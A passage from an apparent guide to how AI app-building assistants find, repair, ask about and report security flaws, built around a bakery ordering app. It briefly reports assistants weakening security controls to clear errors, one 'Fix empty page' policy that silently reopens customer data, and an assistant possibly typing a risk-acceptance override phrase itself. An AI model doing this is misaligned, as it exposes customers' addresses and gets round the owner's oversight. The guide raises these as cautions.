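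The step that adds the staff can fail without an error. If the owner has never created an account in the app, the database finds no matching email address and adds nobody. The assistant then has to build a login for the orders page and ask the owner to sign up. If the app is already live, the assistant should close the table first. Orders will keep arriving, and the owner can read them in the platform's view of the database until the login works. The assistant's report to the owner should start with where to read orders, since that is the change the owner will notice.

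| State of the orders table | Can a stranger read the orders? | Can a guest place an order? | Can the owner read the orders in the app? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the assistant found it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Row-level security on, no policies | No | No | No |
| Tutorial policy only | No | No | No |
| Guest and staff policies | No | Yes | Yes, after signing in |

A check that only tries to read the table as a stranger would pass the last three rows, and the shop is closed in two of them. The assistant has to test as a stranger, a customer and the owner. The stranger's test is short:

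```sql
begin;
set local role anon;
select count(*) from orders;  -- should be 0
rollback;
```

The second line makes the database treat the request as coming from someone who hasn't signed in. Without it, the assistant would probably be using an administrator's connection, which ignores row-level security, so it would see every order even if strangers couldn't. The assistant should also try to add itself to the staff list as a stranger, which the database should refuse.

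The assistant should run the customer's test by filling in the real order form. Many forms save an order and read it back from the database in the same request, perhaps to show an order number. Guests can now add orders but not read them, so the database rejects the whole request and the order is lost. A test that adds a row directly in SQL would miss this. The assistant can fix the problem by changing the form so that it doesn't read the order back, or by saving the order through server code.

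Finally, the assistant signs in with a test account on the staff list and checks that both the new order and the old ones appear. If the owner's page has a "Delivered" button, the button needs another policy, because the staff policy covers only reading. Without one, clicking the button changes nothing and shows no error.

Some platforms make it possible to run these tests away from real customers. Lovable now gives a draft of an app its own database of example data, and applies the changes to the live database when the builder accepts the draft. The example data has to include guest orders, because the tutorial policy may look better than it is if every sample customer has an account.

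Before changing anything, the assistant should save a restore point that records the old rules and code. A copy of the whole database is a poor way to undo the repair, because restoring it would erase any orders placed since. Bolt warns builders that returning to a version from before a fix also removes the security changes, and suggests describing the part they don't want in the chat instead. If the bakery's order form breaks, the assistant should repair the form and keep the table closed to readers, because reopening it would expose every address again.

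### How often repairs fail

In the test by Liu and colleagues, even the best AI systems got repairs like this wrong more than a fifth of the time. On average, about 12% of repairs by the eight models with simpler tools kept the app working but left it open to the attack, 6% stopped the attack but broke something, and 16% left the app open to the attack and also broke something.

So repairs that looked fine but didn't fix the flaw were about twice as common as repairs that fixed it but broke the app. Customers complain only when the app breaks, and an assistant that waits for the baker to report problems would therefore miss the more common failure.

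A repair can also protect one part of the code but not another. Deng and colleagues found 110 flaws of this type, two-thirds of them rated critical or high severity. Some arose because a new protection wasn't applied to older code, and others because a new feature bypassed an existing protection.

Both could happen at the bakery. Suppose the driver's page uses a view called "todays_deliveries". A view is a saved query that an app can read like a table. In Postgres, the database software behind Supabase, a view normally reads data with the permissions of whoever created it, so strangers could still get addresses from the view after the assistant had closed the table. One more line makes the view follow the rules for the person asking:

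```sql
alter view todays_deliveries set (security_invoker = true);
```

The assistant would make the opposite mistake later if the owner asked for gift vouchers and it created a vouchers table without access rules. It therefore has to look for other ways to reach the same data when it makes the repair, and check again whenever it adds a feature.

The repair may also disappear during later work. Suppose the owner hires a second driver, who signs in and sees an empty page. The owner types "The driver's page is empty, make it work", and the assistant adds this:

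```sql
create policy "Fix empty page"
on orders for select using (true);
```

The page fills up, but anyone on the internet can read the orders again. Postgres shows a row if any one of these policies allows it, so the new policy overrides the staff rule without deleting it. Row-level security is still on, so a scan that checks only for that would find nothing wrong. The correct fix was to add the new driver to the staff list.

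Deng and colleagues rated 77% of the 100 flaws they traced to changes like this as critical or high severity. Flaws of this kind also recurred most often when they replayed the original requests. With short, non-expert requests, they recurred in 13 of 27 runs, compared with about a quarter for all flaws together. Those 27 runs cover only nine flaws, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

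Across all 70 flaws, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol reintroduced the flaw in 55 of 210 runs, almost the same as the 54 for the weaker GPT-5.6-Terra. Giving Terra a ready-made set of security instructions cut its number to 25. The instructions also reduced the two problems described here, from 4 of 30 runs to 1 for flaws from incomplete changes and from 13 of 27 to 7 for flaws from "make it work" changes.

Seven out of 27 is still about a quarter, so good instructions aren't enough. Deng and colleagues recommend turning common security requirements into rules that software can check at every stage of development. The bakery's tests for the stranger, the customer and the owner are a start. If the platform saves them and runs them after every change, the stranger's test will fail as soon as the "Fix empty page" change is made, even if the assistant no longer remembers why it closed the table.

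## Asking a question the builder can answer

An assistant that fixes most flaws unprompted still has to ask about some, such as the one in the rota. If the owner has turned off unprompted fixes, the assistant should also ask about the orders table.

### From a setting to a purpose

The assistant needs to find out who may read the orders, and the baker building the app knows that. It is better to ask "Should customers be able to see each other's orders and addresses?" than "Enable row-level security on the orders table?", which is about a database feature.

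The assistant writes a question like this by working out how each answer would affect the app's users, then asking which result the owner wants. The reply can also be more useful than a plain "yes" to the technical version of the question. For example, "No, but my driver needs the addresses" gives the assistant most of what it needs to write the rules.

An owner who clicks "Yes" to the new question out of habit would expose the addresses, so the assistant should label the buttons with who could see them, such as "Only me and my staff" and "Anyone on the internet". The word "customers" in the question also understates the problem, since strangers can read the table too.

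| Technical question | Question about purpose | What the answer settles |
|---|---|---|
| Enable row-level security on the orders table? | Who should be able to see customers' orders and addresses? | Which people the database lets read the table |
| Require authentication on the rota page? | Who should be able to see when your staff are working? | Whether the page needs a sign-in, a private link or neither |
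| Add an update policy for staff? | Should your driver be able to mark orders as delivered? | Whether the driver can change orders or only read them |

If the assistant can't describe any difference that the owner, the staff or the customers would care about, it should make the choice itself.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which questions people can answer. They removed details from 500 real reports of software problems, had two OpenAI models ask for the missing information, and counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer. Answerable questions tended to be small and about things people could see or do, such as which version they were running. Unanswerable ones were often about the software's internals, such as "What is the middleware execution order?"

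They then trained a small model to ask relevant, answerable questions on behalf of a coding agent. The agent solved 36.8% of the problems with its help and 22.4% with no questions. When the researchers left answerability out of the training, the rate fell to 24.4%. The answers came from the original reports, and real people might know more or less than those reports contained.

### What the question should include

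A complete question about the rota might read:

> Anyone with the rota's web address can see your staff's names and when they are working. Who should be able to see it?
>
> - Only staff, who will each need to sign in once on their phone (recommended, because the page shows where named people will be)
> - Anyone with a private link, which staff could pass on to other people
> - Anyone on the internet
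> - I'm not sure
>
> The rota will stay offline until you answer, but the rest of the app can open without it.

The assistant's question starts with who can see what, which the owner can check by opening the page in a private browser window. The assistant then explains what each option would change for the staff. Without that explanation, an owner might choose "Only staff" and find out on Saturday morning that nobody can open the page.

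The recommendation comes with a reason, so that the owner has something to disagree with. The last two sentences tell the owner what happens if they don't reply, because an owner who doesn't know that the rota is on hold until they answer may assume it is already online.

The options include "I'm not sure" because people don't always know what they want. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), which concerns AI agents for engineering design, warns that even engineers may be uncertain, inconsistent or unable to match their needs to the available choices. If the baker picks "I'm not sure", the assistant can ask something easier, such as "Do your staff check the rota on their own phones?"

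### What recommending an answer does

The best evidence on recommendations comes from browser warnings. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues replaced the technical text of Chrome's certificate warning with a short heading and one plain sentence. They tested separately whether people understood the warning and whether they followed it.

Understanding hardly improved. The researchers asked about 300 people per version what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking their email, giving them two answers to choose from. With the new text, 49.2% chose correctly, compared with 37.7% for the old text, but guessing would have scored 50%. The new text didn't help people identify which data was at risk either. When the question concerned a bank's website, 18% correctly chose bank statements with either version, and most people thought everything on the list was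 at risk, including documents on their own computer.

Behaviour changed much more, and nearly all of the change came from the layout. In a field test, 30.9% of people heeded the old warning, 32.1% heeded the new text in the old layout, and 58.3% heeded the new text in a new layout. The new layout made the safe choice a bright blue button and put the unsafe one behind a link labelled "Advanced". After Chrome released the new design to everyone, the rate rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later.

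A platform that wants owners to close the orders table should therefore expect a prominent button to help more than better wording. Half the time, Chrome users decided within 2.1 seconds, which leaves little time to read. Wording may matter more at the bakery, though, because a home address is easier to picture than an attacker on the network. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* (2019) reports that a later Firefox redesign met its goals for both understanding and safe behaviour, so poor understanding may be avoidable.

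Felt and colleagues also suggested making a warning more specific, for example by showing people their own login details, but they did not test this. Once an assistant has read the orders table as a stranger would, it can easily make its warning specific by showing the owner the three newest orders it got back.

This kind of steering is hard to reconcile with respect for autonomy. The new layout changed the decisions of about 26 in every 100 people, with little sign that they understood the danger any better. Felt and colleagues wanted to convince people without confusing, frustrating or tricking them, and considered understanding more important than obedience. But they admitted that they had failed to produce a warning that people understood well.

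The best defence of making the safer button stand out is that no layout is neutral. Two equal buttons also influence people, and with Chrome's old warning most people clicked through to the unsafe site. Those who wanted to continue past the new warning still could. How hard an assistant may push should depend on who would be harmed. A bright button that keeps customers' addresses private is easy to justify. If the owner wants to publish the bakery's daily takings, the assistant should explain why it advises against this and make both buttons equally easy to find.

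Strong steering would also defeat the purpose of asking about the rota, which is to find out what the owner wants. A layout that sways a quarter of people would make the answers less informative. The assistant should recommend an answer in words and give the buttons equal prominence. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) raises the possibility of getting the person's own judgment before revealing the agent's recommendation. The assistant could first ask who uses the rota and where, and then suggest a setting. This takes an extra question, so it makes sense only when the assistant can't tell what the owner wants.

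### Showing people that there is a choice

*HILDE* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when people see the choices that an AI coding tool usually makes for them. The tool, also called HILDE, highlights places in the code where a different choice would matter, lists the alternatives and briefly explains each one. Eighteen people, nearly all students, each did two short tasks with HILDE and two with a tool that ran the same AI model without these features. They could all program, but on average rated their knowledge of software security at 2.1 out of 5.

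Participants' code had 31% fewer vulnerabilities with HILDE. Of the 42 deliberate security repairs, 71% happened with HILDE. One participant who didn't usually think about security felt motivated by the options to pick a safer one. Participants took about twice as long to accept a suggestion with HILDE (76 seconds instead of 36) but did not report significantly more mental effort.

This suggests that people who know little about security often choose well once they see there is a choice. But HILDE offered options such as the names of password-scrambling methods, which would mean nothing to a baker.

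The participants also settled for partial repairs. One task required a program to open files only from a particular folder. People using HILDE often chose an option that blocked the obvious way out of the folder, but none chose the function that would also have blocked shortcuts to files elsewhere. They may have thought a safer option was enough. Every option an assistant offers a baker must be a complete repair, because the baker won't notice if part of it is missing.

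### Which questions to ask, and when

Asking questions helps a great deal when a request leaves things out. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork and had an AI model play the client. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without asking anything, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%.

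Those models asked all their questions before writing any code. When they could keep asking while they worked, Luna's success rate was only 26% and Flash's 13%. Li and colleagues suspect that the models confused their earlier assumptions with the client's newer answers. An assistant should therefore find out who will read the orders before it creates the table.

Unlike the simulated client, who knew every requirement, a baker may not know what they want until they see the page. A good time to ask again is just before publication, when the owner has tried the app but strangers can't yet see the data. Asking then also fits the advice in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that an agent should get explicit approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. After launch, the assistant needs to ask only about situations that earlier answers don't cover, such as a wholesaler wanting to see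 the orders.

An assistant needs more than permission to ask questions. In the engineering study, letting the agent ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions about tasks whose instructions were already complete. The researchers then limited it to asking about points it had marked as assumptions. This stopped the needless questions, but the agent lost three correct results because it didn't ask about some of the points it had marked.

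Other assistants ask too little. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *CONTRA* that models left to decide for themselves asked only 19% of the key questions in a set of programming problems. Their method, CONTRA, keeps a question only if it concerns what the program must do, the request doesn't already answer it, and different answers would change what the program does. To check the last condition, it writes three programs for each of two possible answers and runs all six on the same inputs. It asked 38% of the key questions without asking a larger share of needless ones. When the researchers removed the checks one at a time for one model, removing the check for answers already in the request led to the most needless questions.

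Similar tests would rule out most questions at the bakery:

| Possible question | Ask it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Should visitors need an account to see the menu? | No | The owner's first message already says that they shouldn't |
| Should database rules or server code protect the orders? | No | The owner would see no difference |
| Does anyone else use the orders page? | Only after checking | Usage records may show a phone opening it every morning, so the assistant can ask "Is that your driver?" |
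| Who should be able to see the rota? | Yes | The request doesn't say, and the answers lead to different pages |

But the assistant shouldn't treat silence about security as a decision. Most of the engineers Bappy and colleagues watched left security out of their requests, so a baker who never mentioned a login for the rota has not decided against one.

Fewer questions can work just as well. The small model that Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained averaged 3.0 questions per problem and GPT-5 averaged 5.1, but the coding agent did about as well with help from either. Li and colleagues told their models to avoid a long general questionnaire, keep each message to one topic and group closely related questions. At the bakery, "Who should see the rota?" and "Who should see the delivery list?" belong in the same message.

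### When the owner refuses or wants protection removed

Suppose the owner writes, "Take the login off the orders page, it's driving everyone mad." The assistant should first find out who is annoyed and what they were trying to do. If the driver has to sign in again at every stop, the assistant can keep the driver's phone signed in for a month. If customers keep calling to ask whether their bread is ready, the assistant can add a page where they type in an order number and see "ready" or "not yet", without showing anyone's address.

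The reply can state the consequence and offer an alternative: "Without the login, anyone on the internet could read your customers' addresses. I can keep your driver's phone signed in for a month instead. Would that fix it?" The assistant should state the consequence only once, because repeating it adds no information and teaches the owner to skip the assistant's messages.

If the owner still insists, the assistant's next step depends on who is at risk. It should put the daily takings on an open page, but decline to put customers' addresses there. When it declines, it should say why and carry on with the rest of the work. It shouldn't pretend the change is impossible or build something different without telling the owner.

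The rota falls between these cases. The owner may say that the staff don't mind, but the assistant can't verify that. It could offer to show initials instead of full names, so an open page would reveal less about each person.

The builder may also say no because the assistant has misunderstood the app, for example by trying to hide the phone numbers on the lost-pets noticeboard. Before treating a "no" as a threat to other people, the assistant should ask the builder what those people expected when they gave their details.

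### Answers that the assistant remembers

An assistant that forgets the builder's answers will keep asking the same questions. In June 2026, Lovable introduced "security memory", which stores what builders say when they dismiss a finding, accept it or add context. The scanner and the coding agent both use these answers later, and builders can edit them. Lovable says that in its own testing the feature reduced ignored findings by about 20% and made scans more accurate, but it doesn't describe the tests. Stored context can also lead to more alerts. According to Lovable's *Enterprise features July roundup* (2026), the full code scan looks for problems related to that context, so a note that the orders contain home addresses could lead it to check for problems involving those addresses.

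A wrong answer is dangerous because it lasts as long as a right one. Suppose the database check flags both the menu and the orders table because anyone can access them. Lovable groups findings from the same check into a single row, and the builder can ignore the whole row. A builder thinking only of the menu could choose "This is intended" and also dismiss the warning about the orders.

The scanner might then stop mentioning the orders, and the coding agent might treat open tables as the owner's preference and leave the next one open too. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) warn in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* that the information an agent receives, including notes from earlier sessions, can affect every later action. Lovable also has a general project memory. It tidies this memory automatically but leaves rules that the builder asked for unchanged, so a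 mistaken rule could remain.

Lovable's Security view prompts for a reason when someone ignores a finding, records who ignored it and when, and lets them restore it. But the baker has to suspect a mistake before looking there. Replit tells builders to dismiss findings "you understand and accept". That is sound advice, but a baker can follow it only if the finding is in plain language.

It would be safer to store a narrow answer, such as "Anyone may read product names and prices", and to ask again when the table gains new kinds of data or the app gets a wider audience. Another of Lovable's reasons, "I accept this risk", is appropriate when the exposed data is the daily takings, but not when it is the customers' addresses.

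*Handling false positives*, from Google's open-source project Pigweed, suggests keeping the answer in the code instead. It asks the project's developers to respond to a false alarm by first trying to add a check that rules out the dangerous case. For the bakery, this could be a test that the menu table holds only products and prices. If someone later added suppliers' phone numbers, the test would fail, whereas a stored answer of "This is intended" might stop the scanner from raising an alarm.

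### Explaining without asking

Some problems need an explanation but no question, because the owner has nothing to decide. The leaked email key is one. "Would you like to replace it?" would wrongly suggest that keeping it is a reasonable option. The assistant can write:

> Anyone who looked at your website's code could have copied the key that lets it send email. I have moved the key somewhere private, but anyone who already copied it could still send email as your bakery. Please sign in to Resend, create a new key and add it to the app's private settings. Then place a test order. When the confirmation email arrives, delete the old key in Resend.

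The message covers what strangers could get, what the assistant has done, what could still happen and what the owner has to do. The test order shows the owner that the new key works. The steps are in this sequence because deleting the old key first would stop the confirmation emails.

The same approach works after an unprompted fix, when the owner doesn't have to answer a question but needs to know what changed and how to undo it. If the owner wants to ask something, the platform shouldn't charge for the answer. Lovable currently charges credits for questions about a finding in the project chat, so an owner who wants to understand a flaw before deciding has to pay, while one who clicks "Fix all" without reading anything usually doesn't.

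## Blocking publication

The bakery owner may click "Publish" without answering the question about the rota or replacing the email key. The publish check is the platform's last chance to block the app before strangers can copy what it exposes.

### What happens after the owner clicks "Publish"

A publish check scans the app, labels each finding by severity, and applies a rule for which ones block publication. Lovable's scan covers the database's access rules, the packages the app relies on, and any connection that lets outside AI assistants use the app without signing in. Lovable labels each finding Critical, Warning or Info, and the publish dialog shows a one-line summary, such as "2 critical security issues found".

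By default, none of these findings stops publication. If the app uses Lovable's built-in database and has unresolved critical findings, a second dialog lists up to three of them. The owner can view their details, click "Publish anyway", or send every critical finding to the assistant for repair. After a repair, the owner has to click "Publish" again. An owner who asks for publication in the chat may get the warning too late, because Lovable publishes the app and tells the owner how many critical findings are unresolved.

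An administrator can change this by turning on "Block publishing with critical issues". The setting is available on every plan, and Lovable recommends it for everyone. It is on by default only in new Enterprise workspaces, which are accounts for large companies. Replit has a similar setting among its advanced publishing options, and Enterprise customers can require it for all their apps.

| Platform | Blocking off | Blocking on |
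|---|---|---|
| Lovable | The owner sees the critical findings and can publish anyway | Nobody can publish until someone fixes or ignores every critical finding |
| Replit | The app goes online, and the finding stays available for review | Nobody can publish until someone resolves or dismisses the critical finding |

In a company, an employee sees the warning and an administrator decides whether employees may publish anyway. A baker working alone does both jobs and can turn the setting off or ignore the finding, so even a "block" only adds a step to the warning. Still, the 2009 browser study found that extra steps have some effect.

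A block can also encourage owners to give wrong answers. An owner who wants to open the shop today will notice that answering "This is intended" is quicker than repairing the flaw, and Lovable's security memory may store that answer.

The block also covers only what the scan can find. It could miss the bakery's email key, because it accepts old results from Lovable's advanced checks. A login check that works backwards, like the one in the education app, could also get through. Lovable warns that passing the block doesn't prove an app is secure.

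### When a block is worth the trouble

The best reason to block publication is that the flaw would harm other people in a way nobody could undo. Publication is also a good time to raise the problem, because the owner is at the keyboard, has just tried the app and wants the platform to publish it. A week later, the owner would be busy with everything else in the bakery when the same message arrived. On a first launch, an hour's delay does little harm because no customer depends on the app yet.

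Blocking an update to an app that is already in use can cause harm. Suppose the owner learns that a cake listed as nut-free on the live menu contains nuts. If the publish check blocks the correction because the orders table is exposed, the orders stay exposed and the menu still lists the cake as nut-free. On Lovable, the live site keeps showing the last published version, so blocking the next version doesn't protect anyone from the current one. An owner who never publishes again won't trigger the check at all.

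False alarms also make blocks more harmful, since an owner who can't read code can't easily prove a finding wrong. For packages, Lovable reduces false alarms by leaving out critical flaws that it has confirmed can't affect its apps and those that attackers are unlikely to use, according to an industry estimate. False alarms are harder to avoid in the database check, which may flag the bakery's menu simply for being public.

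Builders may also move to a host that doesn't check for security flaws. The app would still have the flaw, and its customers would lose whatever protection the first platform gave.

### The React flaw of December 2025

Many websites use a library called React to build their pages. A flaw in React known as React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182) let attackers run programs on a website's server by sending it a specially written request. It had the maximum severity score of 10, and only upgrading fixed it completely. Apps with this flaw were good candidates for blocking because the danger was certain, the repair was known, and nobody could have wanted the flaw.

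Hosts began by filtering out attacks. Netlify (2025) turned on a filter on 3 December and told customers that they were no longer vulnerable. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, also filtered attacks but still urged customers to update. Attackers found ways around the hosts' filters within 24 hours of the first public attack code, according to Netlify's *Ongoing response to React2Shell* (2025). Netlify added more filters, and by 8 December it was refusing every new deployment with a vulnerable version. (A deployment is a version of an app that someone puts online.)

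Vercel's *New deployments of vulnerable Next.js applications are now blocked by default* announces the same rule and a setting that lets customers turn it off for this flaw. In an email to customers, copied in an entry dated 8 December in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), Vercel said that it had blocked new deployments and that upgrading was the only way to be safe. It also showed a dashboard banner to customers whose live apps were vulnerable (*React2Shell Security Bulletin*, 2025). For apps made with v0, its own AI app builder, Vercel started rolling out patches automatically, but told builders to click a "Fix with v0" button rather than wait. A button suits a non-expert far better than an instruction to upgrade a package.

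Railway, another host, waited longer to block publication. It first filtered attacks, posted on its forum and on X, and sent emails and in-app notices to customers it had identified as vulnerable. On 16 December, attackers got past the filter and used some customers' apps to mine cryptocurrency. According to *Incident Report* (Dunnagan and Chen, 2025), this also slowed other customers' apps, affecting less than 10% of everything running on Railway. The company started blocking new versions with the flaw only after this attack.

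Google Cloud emailed every customer and told them that the email didn't mean their particular app was at risk, according to a copy posted in the forum thread *React vulnerability*. The person who posted it had to ask others whether their own app was affected, and it wasn't.

| Host | New versions with the flaw | Override | How customers heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | Blocked by 8 December | A setting for this flaw only | Email and dashboard banner |
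| Netlify | Blocked by 8 December | None announced | Updates on its website |
| Railway | Blocked from 16 December | None at first, then a setting that turns off the whole scan | Forum, X, and messages to customers it had identified |
| Google Cloud | Its email asked customers to upgrade | Not applicable | Email to all customers |

The blocks couldn't repair apps that were already online. The apps that attackers hijacked on Railway belonged to owners who hadn't upgraded, and an owner who wasn't planning an update would never have run into the block. Notices reached only some of these owners. One customer complained in Railway's *Security Alert* that they had heard nothing, and an employee replied that the company had version information only for apps built with one of its tools.

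Even with such a well-defined flaw, the check blocked apps that didn't have it. Railway's scan blocked one customer's app because of an old file in a folder the app didn't use. It stopped another customer from releasing an urgent update to server code, although the affected part of the app ran on Vercel and was already safe. Railway's own website failed to build for a similar reason. An employee defended the block as protection for non-technical users and "vibe coders", and said Railway could not offer a way around it.

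The best argument against the block came from a customer called anukari in *Blocking deploy of security vulnerabilities is not acceptable*. Anukari's live app already used the same packages, so a new version would have added no risk, and the block could have stopped an urgent fix for a worse problem. By then the scan was also blocking apps over less serious flaws, which could make a site hang but wouldn't let an attacker take it over. Anukari considered those the customer's own problem. Railway replied that a vulnerable app could harm its neighbours, as the cryptocurrency attack had just shown, but this is a weaker reason to block an app over a flaw that only makes its own site hang.

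Railway later added an override and apologised for its heavy-handed approach. By then, several customers, who were professional developers, had threatened to leave, but it isn't known how many did. A non-expert, such as a baker, would find it harder to move an app but might also be less able to get past a false alarm.

### Apps that are public by default

A block based on severity would probably have missed many of the apps that RedAccess reported in May 2026. Axios reports that RedAccess found 380,000 publicly accessible items, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. Axios confirmed several cases, including a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and a British cabinet supplier's customer service conversations. RedAccess also described a hospital app with staff schedules and summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. If an app like that has no login,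 the mistake is that anyone can open it, and the database and packages can still be working exactly as the assistant set them up.

Three of the companies objected to the report. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said people are supposed to be able to reach public apps, and owners can make an app private with one click. He also said RedAccess had given Replit only 24 hours before going to the press. Lovable said the report it received contained no web addresses or technical details that it could act on. Base44, another AI app builder, accused RedAccess of deliberately withholding the addresses and said the owners of two of the apps had chosen to make them public. Netlify didn't comment.

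These objections are partly valid. Only about 1.3% of the 380,000 items (5,000) were sensitive, so most may well have been public on purpose, and a platform can't fix an app it can't identify. But Masad's answer holds only if the owners knew their apps were public, and some of the tools reportedly made apps public by default. Some of the apps that Axios saw also went offline within days, after the companies heard about them, which suggests at least a few had been made public by mistake.

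A platform can reduce such mistakes by asking who the app is for before it goes online, with no answer preselected. Lovable's publish dialog shows the current audience, but the owner can leave it unchanged, and the usual setting is public. Requiring the owner to choose would add one click.

This would help a company building an internal tool more than it would help the bakery. The bakery's owner would correctly choose "Anyone" for the shop, but that would also make the staff rota public. The assistant has to ask about the rota separately: "The shop will be open to everyone. Should your staff rota be open to everyone too?"

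### Errors that nobody can click through

Browsers already show some errors that visitors cannot dismiss. A website can use a standard called HTTP Strict Transport Security to tell browsers to connect to it only securely. If the site's certificate later fails a check, the browser shows an error with no button for continuing. The website's owner, who knows that the site should always have a valid certificate, makes this decision in advance so that visitors, who can't judge certificates, don't have to.

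An app platform could do something similar. Once the bakery owner has said that only staff may see the orders, the platform can refuse to publish any new version that lets a stranger read them, without offering "Publish anyway". Because the rule comes from the owner's answer, a block is much less likely to be a false alarm than a general warning about open tables. The rule would also catch the "Fix empty page" change, which reopened the orders table by accident.

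Some security experts want the companies that host databases to act too. 404 Media's *App for Quitting Porn Leaked Users' Masturbation Habits* describes an app that exposed information about more than 600,000 people, including about 100,000 who had said they were minors. A researcher warned the app's creator, who promised to fix the problem quickly, didn't, and later denied there was a leak. The app used Firebase, Google's platform for building apps. Dan Guido, who runs the security firm Trail of Bits, said Google was in the best position to help. He said it could detect open database rules and then warn loudly, block live apps from using them, or make the owner explicitly accept them. He said Amazon had done this successfully for its S3 storage service.

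A database host can check apps that are already online and protect people who have moved to an app builder with no checks of its own. But it knows less than the assistant about what each table is for. It may be unable to tell the bakery's menu from its orders if anyone can read both tables. The host should therefore ask for an explanation when a table is open, and reserve firm blocks for tables that plainly hold private details. A stronger warning might have made no difference for the app for quitting porn, because its creator had already heard about the flaw from a person.

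### Measures short of a full block

The platform often doesn't have to choose between keeping the whole app offline and publishing it with the flaw.

It can put the app behind a login. Even on its free plan, Lovable lets builders publish to invited people only. That would suit an app just for the bakery's staff, but not the shop, because customers couldn't order. A login on the website also wouldn't protect an open orders table, since strangers could still query the database directly. The login also has to check who is signing in. The app for quitting porn required users to sign in, but Firebase's default settings made it easy for anyone to do so.

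The owner could also publish the app with sample data, for example to show a business partner the shop with invented customers and cakes. This protects existing records but not new ones, because a real customer who finds the order form may type in a real address. The assistant should turn off the form or make it discard what people enter. Lovable also offers view-only preview links, which last seven days on its cheaper plans. Anyone with a link can open the unfinished app without an account, unless the link has a password, so these links are a poor choice for an app that already holds real orders.

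For the bakery, the best measure is usually to turn off only the exposed part, so the shop can open today while the rota stays offline. The assistant has to block access to the rota page and the database table behind it, not just remove the button that leads there.

If none of these measures works, the assistant can delay publication and explain why:

> I haven't put the app online yet because anyone with the web address could see when your staff are working. You can open the shop now without the rota, or tell me who should be able to see it.

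The message gives the owner two ways forward, and neither requires knowing what a database rule is.

For an app that is already live, anukari suggested emailing the owner a deadline and blocking new versions only after the deadline passes. This is sensible for an outdated package that nobody is attacking yet, but too slow for an exposed orders table. The assistant should close off access to the table immediately and still allow the unrelated menu correction to be published.

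### Who may override a block

An owner may want to override a block because they think the finding is wrong, or because they accept it but want to publish anyway. A single "Publish anyway" button doesn't show which reason applies.

| What the owner says | Who can approve it | What the override should require |
|---|---|---|
| "The menu is meant to be public" | The owner | The assistant checks that the table holds only products and prices |
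| "I don't mind competitors seeing my daily takings" | The owner | One plain statement of what strangers could see |
| "This update corrects an allergy warning" | The owner | The new version exposes nothing that the live one doesn't, and the assistant deals with the old exposure separately |
| "The scan is wrong, but it won't let me publish" | Someone at the platform | Evidence, such as a test in which a stranger gets no data |
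| "I know strangers can read the orders, publish it anyway" | Nobody | A repair, or one of the lesser measures |

The last row is stricter than Lovable's or Replit's current rules. It applies only after a test confirms that strangers can read other people's private data. The owner can't consent on the customers' behalf, and since the assistant can usually block public access to the database table in minutes, the owner loses little by being unable to override the rule.

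Someone at the platform has to handle disputed findings because the baker has no administrator to ask. This would cost money. A slow reply could also keep a business offline for days, so the platform should let people publish the undisputed parts of the app while they wait.

Lovable already has an approval process for large companies, and smaller customers could use a simpler version. An employee who needs approval writes a short note saying what the app is for and why it should go online now. The approver sees the note with a screenshot and has to give a reason for refusing. An approval ends when something relevant changes, such as who can view the app. For public apps, it also expires after 14 days unless the company chooses a different period. An approval for the bakery's menu could also end if someone added suppliers' phone numbers to the table.

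An override should also apply to only one finding. Vercel's setting lets through only the React flaw. Railway's setting turns off the whole package scan, so an owner who uses it to get past one false alarm loses the warning about the next real flaw. People do use it this way. In *False positive security scan blocking deployment*, a customer, heloy702, asked for a way to mark a single finding as false, and another user recommended Railway's setting. In *Deployment blocked by Next.js vulnerability, but Next is not in dependencies*, another customer, koala-gentil, reported that the scan kept blocking an app that didn't use Next.js.

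A customer has to type "I_ACCEPT_THE_RISKS" to use Railway's override. Typing a phrase shows that someone acted deliberately, but not that they understood the danger. It may not even show that a person was involved, because an owner who says "It won't publish, sort it out" could prompt an AI assistant to enter the phrase itself. The assistants in Deng and colleagues' audit similarly weakened security controls to get rid of errors. The platform should therefore accept an override only from the owner's own account, on a screen that the assistant can't operate.

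## Recording what was changed

The platform should record any override, along with every repair the assistant makes without asking. The builder and anyone who works on the app later need this record.

The assistant should report even a successful repair, because the owner may have to adjust or undo it, for example to give the driver access again. A later assistant may also remove the repair, as in the "Fix empty page" change, if nothing explains why the rule is strict. And somebody may have used the flaw before the assistant found it, in which case closing the orders table doesn't recover the data they copied.

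### The email key

The bakery's email key still works after the assistant moves it to the server. Anyone who saved the site's published files has a copy, and the key is also in the code history, where programmers can retrieve earlier versions of the code.

GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* lists revoking or replacing the key as the first step. Erasing it from the history is much harder, because copies remain in other people's downloads of the code and in GitHub's cached pages. GitHub says this may not be worth the trouble once the key no longer works. The assistant should focus on getting the owner to replace the key.

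Creating a new key doesn't always disable the old one. Supabase's *Rotating Anon, Service, and JWT Secrets* describes a type of key that stays valid after it is replaced, until someone separately clicks "Revoke". An owner who sees a test email arrive with the new key could easily stop there, leaving the old key active. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that more than 64% of a set of leaked keys and passwords that worked in 2022 still worked when retested in January 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked keys, so it has an interest in the number, but a baker is unlikely to disable a leaked key faster than the companies that left those active.

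The assistant should keep the job open in the record until the old key is dead. Replit does this for package patches. Once the builder has applied one, the flaw appears as "pending republish" until a new version is online. The email key could have similar stages:

| Stage | Does a copied key still work? | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Key moved to the server | Yes | The owner creates a new key |
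| New key in use | Yes | The owner deletes the old key |
| Old key deleted | It shouldn't | The assistant tries the old key and expects a refusal |
| Old key refused | No | The owner looks for emails that the bakery didn't send |
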